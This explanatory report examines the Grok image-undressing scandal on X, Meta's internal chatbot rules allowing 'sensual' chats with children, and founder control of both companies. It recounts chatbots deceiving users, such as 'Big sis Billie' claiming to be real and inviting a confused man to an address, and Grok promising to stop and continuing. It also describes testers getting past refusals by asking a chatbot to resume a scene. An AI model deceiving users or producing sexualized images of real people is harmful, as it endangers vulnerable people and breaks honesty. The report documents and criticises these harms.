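Safety staff at X had been worried for longer. In meetings and messages, they repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make potentially illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues. Another person told Gold that staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk himself about inappropriate content. If so, he had heard the general complaint, but it isn't clear whether anyone told him what the new editing feature might do.

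The warnings also had to get from X to xAI, which had owned X since March. X's safety staff could see that Grok endangered their network, but they found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact and had little or no say over what Grok posted. The two companies were not managing their risks as one firm, although people who worry about reputational spillover tend to assume that an integrated firm will. X had also cut some of the people who might have helped. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety.

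Users had also warned publicly in June 2025 that Grok was answering requests to undress women in photographs, and one post about it got more than 27 million views. A month later, the Hitler posts overshadowed the warning.

Several former employees blame the company's attitude. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, one told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. Another said many colleagues had grown disillusioned with the focus on sexual content, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. Musk said of the departures that xAI had parted with some people in a restructuring to work faster.

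One former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). According to The American Bazaar, Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, whom he accuses of opposing safety measures and retaliating against those who wanted them. His claims are unproven, but they are a reason not to attribute every decision to Musk.

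### Image editing comes to X

In December 2025, xAI added its image editing tools to X. Anyone with an account could reply to a photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how X made fake sexual images of real people easier to create and share. Someone who wanted such an image used to have to find a suitable tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. Each step took effort, and sharing the image was a separate decision. On X, the tool and the photograph were already in the same place, and making the image also published it, so a person could do all of this on a passing impulse.

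Victims could also do little to avoid it. Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. This is harmless when someone wants a claim checked, but it also let a stranger have a woman's picture altered directly underneath her post, where she and her followers would see the result. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Landers, Cuevas and Craig, in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, that staying off X was no protection because other people can post your picture.

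X's existing protections were of little use because they mainly found sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, which doesn't include newly generated ones.

The craze may have begun with consenting adults. The AI detection company Copyleaks found that adult-content creators had asked Grok for sexualized pictures of themselves to use as marketing, and that other users almost immediately requested similar pictures of women who had not consented. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body.

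Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Musk's posts probably contributed, since few people on X have a bigger audience, but the feature was new and the trend had already started, so no one can tell how much of the increase was due to him. Every reply also showed other users what Grok would do.

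David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works". Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok was producing far more sexual images than that every day, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because a video takes more work than a picture.

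### Counting the images

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualized and 101 as sexualized images of people who were probably children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures. CCDH then assumed that the other images were like the sample:

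12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Each sampled image thus stands for about 230 others. If the sample was random, the sampling error on the larger figure is small, about 30,000 in either direction at the usual 95% confidence level. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualized images includes photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, but also of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably be included. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs, how many of the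 originals were already sexual, or how many of the people shown had consented, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The total is therefore not a count of victims or of nonconsensual intimate images.

AI classifiers make mistakes too. Fontana and colleagues used a different model to find such images in a later sample, and a person who checked all 2,643 conversations it flagged confirmed only 1,526. Their category was narrower and harder to judge than revealing clothing, so CCDH's error rate may well be lower.

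The best check on CCDH's estimate is the New York Times' count. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

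The Times and CCDH nearly agree on the number of sexual images of women, although they used different samples and methods. The Times's figure of 1.8 million covers only women, and CCDH's total of 3 million includes just under 2 million images of women. The two estimates could still share a bias, since both relied on AI models to decide what was sexual.

A third count is harder to reconcile with these. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour during one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). CCDH's estimate averages about 11,400 an hour. Yet Oh put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%, compared with CCDH's 65%, as TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reports. She must have found far fewer images in total,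 either because Grok produced fewer that day or because her method missed some.

Bouchaud used an AI model to find people who looked 18 or younger among 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, then checked the results by hand and identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the images, less than a third of CCDH's rate, but at that rate, 4.6 million images would still include about 7,000 like these. Most of Bouchaud's period came before the peak, and judging age from a picture is difficult, so the true number is uncertain, though it was very probably in the thousands.

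### Musk's reactions and his defence

Musk first responded to some of the images with laughter and praised the growth in X's use, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. On 3 January he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Lawfare criticizes him for then starting to charge for the image generator instead of taking it offline until it was safe.

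In mid-January, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and added, "Literally zero" (quoted in Sherwood News, *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*). He said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal because its operating principle is to obey the laws of each country or state. He added that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts produced something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately.

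CCDH's figures do not refute the narrow claim about naked children, because most of the images it counted may have shown people in swimwear or underwear. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works against child sexual abuse online, had more direct evidence. A week earlier, it had reported that dark web users were sharing criminal images, including topless pictures of girls, that they said they had made with Grok (Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026)). If they were telling the truth, such images existed, though Musk may not have known of them.

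His statement about the law does not go far enough, because a system that refuses only illegal requests will produce a degrading picture of a woman without her consent wherever the law permits it. xAI's own policy was stricter, since it prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. Grok often produced images that broke this policy, whether or not they were illegal.

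The hacking claim fits the evidence worst. Breaking a chatbot's safeguards usually takes some skill or persistence, but Bouchaud found that Grok complied with openly sexual requests, some of them about minors. It also seems unlikely that so many users were skilled attackers. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and is suing xAI, told CBS that Grok replied that she did not consent and that it would stop, then kept producing pictures of her. The reply was only generated text and did not change what Grok would do for the next user.

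A better version of the defence is that effective safeguards are difficult even for a company acting in good faith, because users are creative in getting around them, as Pfefferkorn told Landers and colleagues. American law also makes no exception for research or testing involving images of child abuse, so developers risk prosecution if they check whether their own model will produce them. Other companies have had failures too. Gold mentions that researchers found videos on OpenAI's Sora app of what appeared to be minors in sexualized clothing or positions.

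But xAI could evidently prevent most of these images on X within two weeks once it decided to. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. xAI's separate app and website still produced far more explicit images. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a developer can scan photographs for children and make the model more cautious if a child appears in one. He added that such guardrails slow responses, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. A company with a reputation to protect should be willing to accept these drawbacks.

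The company was still blaming users in November 2026, when Oregon and Virginia sued it. It said people who tried to make such material had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", in a statement quoted in Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. That description may fit the later abuse somewhat better, since a fairly small group was responsible for much of it, though Grok was still complying with their requests. Fontana and colleagues studied about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok generated an image. In about 3% of them, Grok fulfilled a request for a sexualized image of a real person, and 170 users accounted for over half of these cases.

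### Intent, neglect or misjudgement?

xAI clearly intended Grok to produce sexual content. The waiver, Ani's instructions and spicy mode all point the same way, and Musk defended the last of these in public. California's attorney general likewise treats explicit content as part of the design, in California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

It is much less clear that anyone intended Grok to undress real people without their consent. Virginia alleges that xAI saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in such images, and Oregon alleges that it knowingly left out necessary safeguards. No court has tested either claim yet, and no published document shows an executive ordering these images or accepting them for the sake of growth. xAI's policy forbade them, and in August the company had not allowed spicy mode on uploaded photographs. There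 is no sign that anyone at the company wanted sexual images of children.

Neglect is easier to establish. xAI had warnings of the danger from X's safety staff, from its own labellers' daily work and from fifteen organizations that predicted almost exactly what happened. It then released an image-editing tool to everyone on X, just as three of its senior safety people were leaving. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) calls the outcome the result of "foreseeable and purposeful choices". The outcome was foreseeable, and the decision to release the tool with so few limits was purposeful, but the letter offers no evidence that xAI intended the harm itself.

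Misjudgement may explain why xAI left the tool open in the last days of December. Musk's bikini picture suggests that he saw the feature as a source of jokes, and he may not have grasped that having a stranger make such a picture of you is very different from making one of yourself. But on 1 January, an xAI employee answered a complaint about children by promising to look into tighter guardrails. The tool stayed open to every user for another week, and after the first day or two xAI was choosing to leave it open.

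xAI did not give up sexual content afterwards, either. In March 2026, Musk declared that anything allowed in an R-rated film was allowed in Grok Imagine. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares, its filing warned investors that features such as spicy mode could bring "reputational damage, user or advertiser backlash", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. By then the company had put the risk in writing, and it kept the feature.

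## What did Meta's rules let its chatbots say to children, and who set them?

xAI's written policy forbade many of the images that Grok produced. Meta's written rules allowed conduct that the company later said it should never have permitted. They were in an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. The journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed its contents on 14 August 2025, in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025).

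The document, more than 200 pages long, covered Meta AI and the company's other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

### What the rules allowed

The Content Risk Standards defined which chatbot answers were acceptable, but these were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", in the words that Horwitz quotes. The people who trained the chatbots used the document to decide which answers to discourage, so they probably did not discourage those it listed as acceptable, even if Meta would have preferred different ones.

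The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. The examples of acceptable replies included admiring remarks about a child's body and romantic scenes with physical affection. The standards did prohibit describing sexual acts to a child during role-play, and describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. As worded, the second rule did not protect teenagers, although Meta offered the chatbots to anyone aged 13 or over. One of the permitted compliments was for an eight-year-old, so whoever wrote it seems to have expected children below the minimum age to use the chatbots.

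The rules on race similarly banned hate speech but made a large exception, letting Meta AI write statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, such as race. One example of an acceptable answer was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

The standards barred Meta AI from giving definitive medical advice with phrases such as "I recommend", but they let a chatbot tell someone that the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer involves healing crystals. The stated reason was that no Meta policy required information to be accurate, according to Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Chats opened with a notice that the information might be wrong. The rule mostly restricted wording, since a false statement about the usual treatment could mislead a frightened patient just as badly as a false recommendation.

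The rules also let Meta AI invent damaging claims about real people if it added that the claims were untrue. The document's example was an article saying that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection.

The rules were stricter elsewhere. They required Meta AI to reject requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift, and suggested deflecting a request for a topless one with a picture of her holding a very large fish. They allowed pictures of fights but not of gore. Whoever wrote them had thought in some detail about what would embarrass the company or hurt someone, which makes the passages about children harder to understand.

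Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would permit some of this material, such as the passage about race. She told Horwitz that letting a user post troubling content on a platform is different from a company producing it. She said the legal consequences of that difference are unsettled, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

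The distinction between a user's post and a chatbot's output also matters for a company's reputation. When a user posts something racist on Facebook, Meta can say that it dislikes the post but values free expression. It can't easily say that about a paragraph its own chatbot wrote. The distinction is slightly less clear for Meta's chatbots because users created most of the personas by customizing a Meta template. But Meta's model still wrote the words, and Meta's staff had decided which words were acceptable.

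### Was it a mistake?

Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Horwitz asked about them in early August. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was authentic but said the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited content that sexualizes children and sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

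The explanation could be true. Few people read every example in a 200-page document before approving it, and Meta may well have had a stricter general policy that the examples contradicted. Some of its senior safety staff wanted stricter rules.

But the passages look deliberate. There were several, and they included limits, so somebody had considered when romantic talk with a child became unacceptable. Lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist then approved them. People familiar with the chatbots' training also told Horwitz that Meta treated romantic overtures as a feature of products open to 13-year-olds.

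Meta also had good reason to check its rules months earlier. On 26 April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots were engaging in sexual role-play with minors' accounts. Three days later, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), senators complained to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, about the company's decision to loosen its guidelines. On 27 May a coalition of 28 state attorneys general demanded answers, according to the Alaska Attorney General's *Attorney General Taylor Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Address AI Sex Exploitation* (2025). A serious review would have started with the document that defined acceptable behaviour, but the passages stayed in it until August.

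Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots as early as September 2023, complained that the company did not revise the rules until Reuters made them public. Meta revised them slightly earlier, but only after it knew that an article was coming.

So Meta's word "erroneous" is more believable as a later judgement of the passages than as an explanation of how they got into the document. Meta did not call the rest of the document a mistake. It did not comment on the examples about race and the royal family, and it kept the rules that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults. It also declined to give Reuters the revised version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

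### How the chatbots behaved

Meta's chatbots were often less careful than even its permissive rules required. The best evidence from before Reuters exposed the document is in Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article, *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). After learning that Meta staff were worried, the Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations with the chatbots, starting in January 2025, and posed as users of different ages.

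Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. Many user-created chatbots did the same, and some posed as minors in sexual scenarios with adults.

The chatbots often refused or tried to steer a young user towards something innocent, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get around this by asking the chatbot to return to the previous scene. This shows why it was risky to permit romance with children and forbid only sex. When a chatbot continues a romantic story one reply at a time, the story can become sexual through a series of small steps, and the rules allowed the first of them.

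A Meta spokesman called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". His objection was fair as far as frequency goes, since the Journal gave no failure rate and most users do not behave like reporters testing a product. However, a Meta employee's note described internal tests in which the AI broke its rules within a few prompts, even after the tester claimed to be 13. Meta's staff had also found that people mainly wanted companionship from its AI personas, often with romantic overtones, so it was realistic to expect that a teenager might try to start a romantic conversation.

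Meta had signed contracts worth up to seven figures for the voices of celebrities, including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench, and had assured them it would keep their voices out of sexual conversations. The Journal's testers, including one who claimed to be 14, still heard the voices in such conversations. Disney objected that a chatbot with Bell's voice had talked about romantic encounters as the princess she plays in *Frozen*, and demanded that Meta stop misusing its characters.

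After hearing the Journal's findings, Meta restricted sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors. Some independent evidence suggests this helped. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, worked with a Stanford mental health laboratory to test Meta AI using accounts that posed as teenagers. It found in *Meta AI* that the product was "much better" than before at filtering sexual content for teenagers but still failed to block some explicit role-play.

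In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that, in the same tests, Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations where the tester clearly mentioned self-harm or suicide. It sometimes helped to plan a suicide or an extreme diet. Common Sense Media (2025) published the results on 28 August and urged that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. Its researchers still got similar answers on 12 September.

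Common Sense Media was campaigning against the product and its testers were looking for failures, so one in five is not an estimate of how Meta AI treated every teenager in distress. But The Washington Post reviewed the tests and reproduced many of the results. Other companies' chatbots had some of the same weaknesses. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, like Meta AI, consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions in teenagers, despite recent improvements in how they handled explicit talk of suicide.

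Torney also complained about how Meta responded to Common Sense Media's findings, which the group had sent the company two business days before publication. He said other AI companies typically responded through their product safety staff, but only Meta's crisis communications team got in touch. If so, Meta was worried about its reputation but acted on that worry by managing the news. Arguing with critics is usually a quicker and cheaper way for a company to protect its name than fixing a product.

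### Big sis Billie

The most serious known harm involved an adult, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and recently become confused. In March 2025 he exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that presented itself as an older sister. It flirted with him, told him several times that it was real, and gave him an address in New York. His wife, daughter and the police could not talk him out of going. On the evening of 25 March, while hurrying to catch a train, he fell in the dark near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

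Meta had created this persona itself. It introduced the original Billie in 2023 as one of 28 AI characters, using the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. It deleted the characters within a year but left a variant of Billie on Messenger.

Horwitz read the whole transcript, which the family provided and which is only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue had invited his "sister" to visit, but he never said he wanted romantic role-play. He told the chatbot he was confused after a stroke. When it declared romantic feelings for him, he suggested they meet first, and the chatbot proposed that weekend. He repeatedly asked whether it was real.

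Meta warned users at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few replies pushed the warning off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type beneath Billie's name, but the name also had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

He set out for that address because Billie, a Meta chatbot, had invited him there. The chatbot did not directly cause his fall, and a man in his condition might have come to harm on some other evening. The Content Risk Standards placed no restriction on chatbots telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them, so Billie's behaviour did not break the rules. Four months after the man's death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

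Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots claim to be real, but said that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be her. Wongbandue's daughter, Julie, said she could understand a company trying to grab a user's attention, perhaps to sell something, but not why the chatbot had to lie about being real.

### The celebrity chatbots

Later in August, Reuters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's platforms that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway, without permission. During several weeks of testing, the chatbots routinely made sexual advances, and many insisted that they were the real person. When a tester asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots imitating adults produced realistic images of the celebrities in lingerie or in the bath. A chatbot imitating a 16-year-old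 actor produced a shirtless picture of him.

These images broke Meta's rules. Stone said that Meta's tools should not have created them and blamed poor enforcement. This defence is stronger here than for the romantic conversations with children, because the Content Risk Standards required Meta AI to refuse sexual pictures of celebrities. He also said that imitations of celebrities were acceptable if Meta had labelled them as parody, but some had no such label.

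Some of these chatbots are harder to excuse because a Meta employee made them. Users made most of the chatbots, but Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reports that a product leader in Meta's generative AI division made at least three, including two of Swift. Stone said the employee had created them for product testing. However, data displayed by the chatbots showed that users had interacted with her creations, which also included a dominatrix, more than 10 million times. With that much use, either the testing was very public or Meta was not keeping track of what its own staff released.

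Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the celebrity chatbots qualified for the legal protection given to some imitations, because they used the stars' images without turning them into something new. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, was worried about stalkers. A chatbot that claims to be a famous singer and invites a lonely fan to her home could endanger both the singer and the fan. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before Reuters published its article.

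### Zuckerberg's wish for looser limits

Meta's early chatbots had strict limits on racy conversation, which suited a company that sold advertising and welcomed users of all ages. So concern for reputation restrained Meta at first. The Wall Street Journal traces the change to the 2023 Defcon hacker conference. In a contest there to make companies' chatbots misbehave, Meta's was far less likely to misbehave than its rivals' chatbots, but it was also more boring, much as BlenderBot had been the year before.

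Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. People familiar with the episode said that Meta responded by loosening the limits. It made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Employees warned that this would give adults access to sexualized underage characters and expose real minors to chatbots that would take part in sexual fantasies. Meta went ahead, and the Journal's tests later found both problems.

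Two people gave Horwitz similar accounts of 2024 meetings in which Zuckerberg scolded managers for releasing companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. That autumn, according to employees, he asked why Meta's chatbots could not use information from a person's profile, send the first message or join a video call, and why they needed such strict guardrails. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said.

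Meta's chatbots were not yet very popular in 2024, so he had little to gain from them at the time, but the remark suggests he was worried about losing the next kind of social network to a rival. Someone with that worry would see an enormous potential gain in releasing a companion, and might accept the risk of even a bad scandal.

These accounts deserve caution. They come mostly from unnamed current and former employees, some of whom had lost arguments about safety. Horwitz wrote both the Journal and Reuters articles, so they are not fully independent. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. But the accounts are consistent with one another and with what Zuckerberg was saying in public.

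### Friends for the lonely

In April 2025 Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the average American had fewer than three friends but wanted something like 15. He said AI could supply some of the connection that most people wanted but lacked, though he did not think it would replace friendships between people, which he called better in many ways. He expected the stigma around relationships with AI to fade once society could explain why they were valuable.

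His figures were imprecise. Quartz suggests he was probably referring to a 2023 Pew survey, in which 40% of American adults had three or fewer friends and 38% had five or more. The typical American therefore had at least four. About 8% had none, however, and for them the idea of an AI friend is worth considering. Even Wongbandue's widow, who objected to the flirting, said she could see a use for a companion that helped older people out of depression.

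Zuckerberg was also reluctant to set limits in advance. He said that being too prescriptive at the start often "cuts off value", because people are smart and know what is good for them. In his experience, when a product's designer thinks a habit is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. But he accepted that a company should design its products to minimize the occasional harm.

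This principle is defensible for adults, and it is close to how many people think about drinking or gambling, but it fails for the people who were harmed or at greatest risk. The law and most parents assume that a 13-year-old does not always know what is good for him, particularly in romance. Wongbandue could not judge what the chatbot was, and he had not asked it to flirt. The principle also assumes that people value what they use a lot. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the best way to keep people using a product is to prey on their desire to be "seen, to be validated, to be affirmed".

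### The messages in New Mexico's case

In December 2023 New Mexico sued Meta over the exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram, and the state later won a $942 million judgment, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). During the case the state obtained internal Meta emails and messages about the chatbots, and these became public on 26 January 2026. They were written at the time of the decisions, unlike the recollections of former employees.

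Meta's senior safety staff objected before the companions came out in early 2024. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because they sexualize minors.

An employee reported in February 2024 that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. He thought the company should present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship". He used similar language about other products, saying in a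 recorded deposition for the same case that he had resisted censoring Meta's platforms, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*.

In messages from March 2024, two Meta employees discussed Mark Zuckerberg's rejection of parental controls for the chatbots. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". The exchange also mentioned work on romantic chatbots that Meta would allow people under 18 to use.

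New Mexico argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. Stone replied that the state was "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots unavailable to younger users and to prevent adults from creating under-18 characters for romance.

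Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) supports part of that reply. The February message records both limits, so the state's picture of a chief executive who rejected safeguards is too simple. A state suing a company will naturally choose documents that help its case. None of the documents cited in the filing was a message or memo by Zuckerberg, so they show what other people said he wanted. Managers who disliked parental controls might have found it convenient to cite him.

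However, Stone's examples do not address the message about parental controls, and any limits Zuckerberg asked for did not hold. A year later, the Journal's testers could still have sexual conversations with Meta AI using accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and adults could still role-play romances with characters who described themselves as high-school pupils. Zuckerberg's reported wish to protect minors had much less effect than his complaint that the chatbots were too cautious, after which, employees recalled, Meta loosened the rules.

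The dispute about teenagers' access followed a similar course. According to the Journal, safety staff first proposed barring younger teenagers from companion chatbots, and Zuckerberg vetoed the proposal. Staff then lobbied for a long time and enlisted more senior executives. In late 2024 he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from chatbots that other users had created, but Meta's own chatbot stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over. The Journal's account of this rests partly on documents from the time, which makes it stronger evidence than most of the recollections.

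It is unclear how much of the Content Risk Standards Zuckerberg knew about. After the Reuters article, Senator Josh Hawley asked Meta for any material on these risks that it had prepared for senior leaders (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). No published message shows that Zuckerberg read or approved the passages about children. The fairest reading is that he pushed for livelier chatbots with fewer limits, and that managers, lawyers and policy staff turned this into detailed rules, some of which allowed more than he had reportedly wanted for younger teenagers.

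Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, foresaw the damage to the company's reputation. He wrote in an email that he thought its approach to sexualized companions was unwise, and he feared that teenagers might use them mainly for sexual conversation. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, and he described a backlash from society as inevitable. He must have written this before the Journal's article appeared, since he had left the job by then. It was his job to warn of reputational damage, but Meta still kept romantic role-play available to teenagers.

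## How far does owner control explain the firms' tolerance?

At most large companies, an executive who loses an argument, as Clegg did, can hope that the board or large investors will take it up. At Meta and SpaceX, the board and investors could do little, because Zuckerberg and Musk each hold most of the votes. Both men were therefore free to ignore the threat of reputational damage, which partly explains why it did not restrain their companies. But Google's founders have the same power, and Meta's other shareholders have lately shown little wish to restrain the company over its reputation.

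### Votes and money at stake

Dual-class shares give founders or insiders more votes per share than outside investors. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares as Class B stock with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90 as Class A stock with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, but only 10% of the money at stake. If a scandal takes $1 billion off the company's value, he loses $100 million and public shareholders lose $900 million, but they can't remove him. At ten votes a share, a founder needs only slightly more than one eleventh of the shares to outvote everyone else.

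Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that he holds 60.8% of the votes. Its share counts imply that he owns about 13.5% of the stock, so other investors bear about 86% of any fall in Meta's value.

Musk has more votes, and he has more at stake. SpaceX expected him to hold 82.4% of the votes after its June 2026 share sale, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares they were allowed to. Other figures, such as the 79% in The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), are from before the sale. SpaceX valued 3% of its stock at about $53 billion, which at $135 a share implies roughly 13 billion shares. Musk had a little under half of them, worth more than $800 billion at that price. A scandal that cut SpaceX's value by 1% would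 therefore cost him more than $8 billion.

These figures describe SpaceX after both Grok scandals. Musk already controlled xAI during the scandals, but it was still a private company with no public shareholders to vote. The 2026 share structure can't have caused decisions that xAI made in 2025, but it matters for what happens after any future scandal.

### What outside shareholders can still do

Nasdaq, where Meta trades and SpaceX applied to list, treats a company as "controlled" if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to choose directors and set executives' pay. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions. Meta could do the same but has chosen not to. It counts 11 of its 12 directors as independent, and their leader can call a board meeting without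 Zuckerberg's agreement.

Those directors still depend on Zuckerberg for their seats. In May 2026 John Elkann, who had missed more board and committee meetings than most of his colleagues, won re-election with 83% of the votes cast. Without Zuckerberg's shares he would have had about 45%, according to *Meta AGM Results* by the blogger corpgov. Directors may still speak their minds, but they can't threaten to replace Zuckerberg as chief executive.

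Musk's position is even stronger. He is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and only Class B shareholders can remove him from the board or as chief executive or chairman. They also elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B shares exist. Musk could therefore sell enough stock to lose his majority of the overall vote and still choose most of the board, if he kept a majority of the Class B shares.

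Outside shareholders can usually also put a proposal to a vote or bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX's bylaws reserve both options for holders of at least 3% of the shares, the $53 billion stake mentioned above. A proposal's backers must also have held their shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so the backers would have to solicit Musk himself.

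Much smaller investors can get a proposal heard at Meta than at SpaceX. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, reports that the backers of a child-safety proposal at Meta held just over $800 million of its stock. At SpaceX, they would have needed about 66 times as much.

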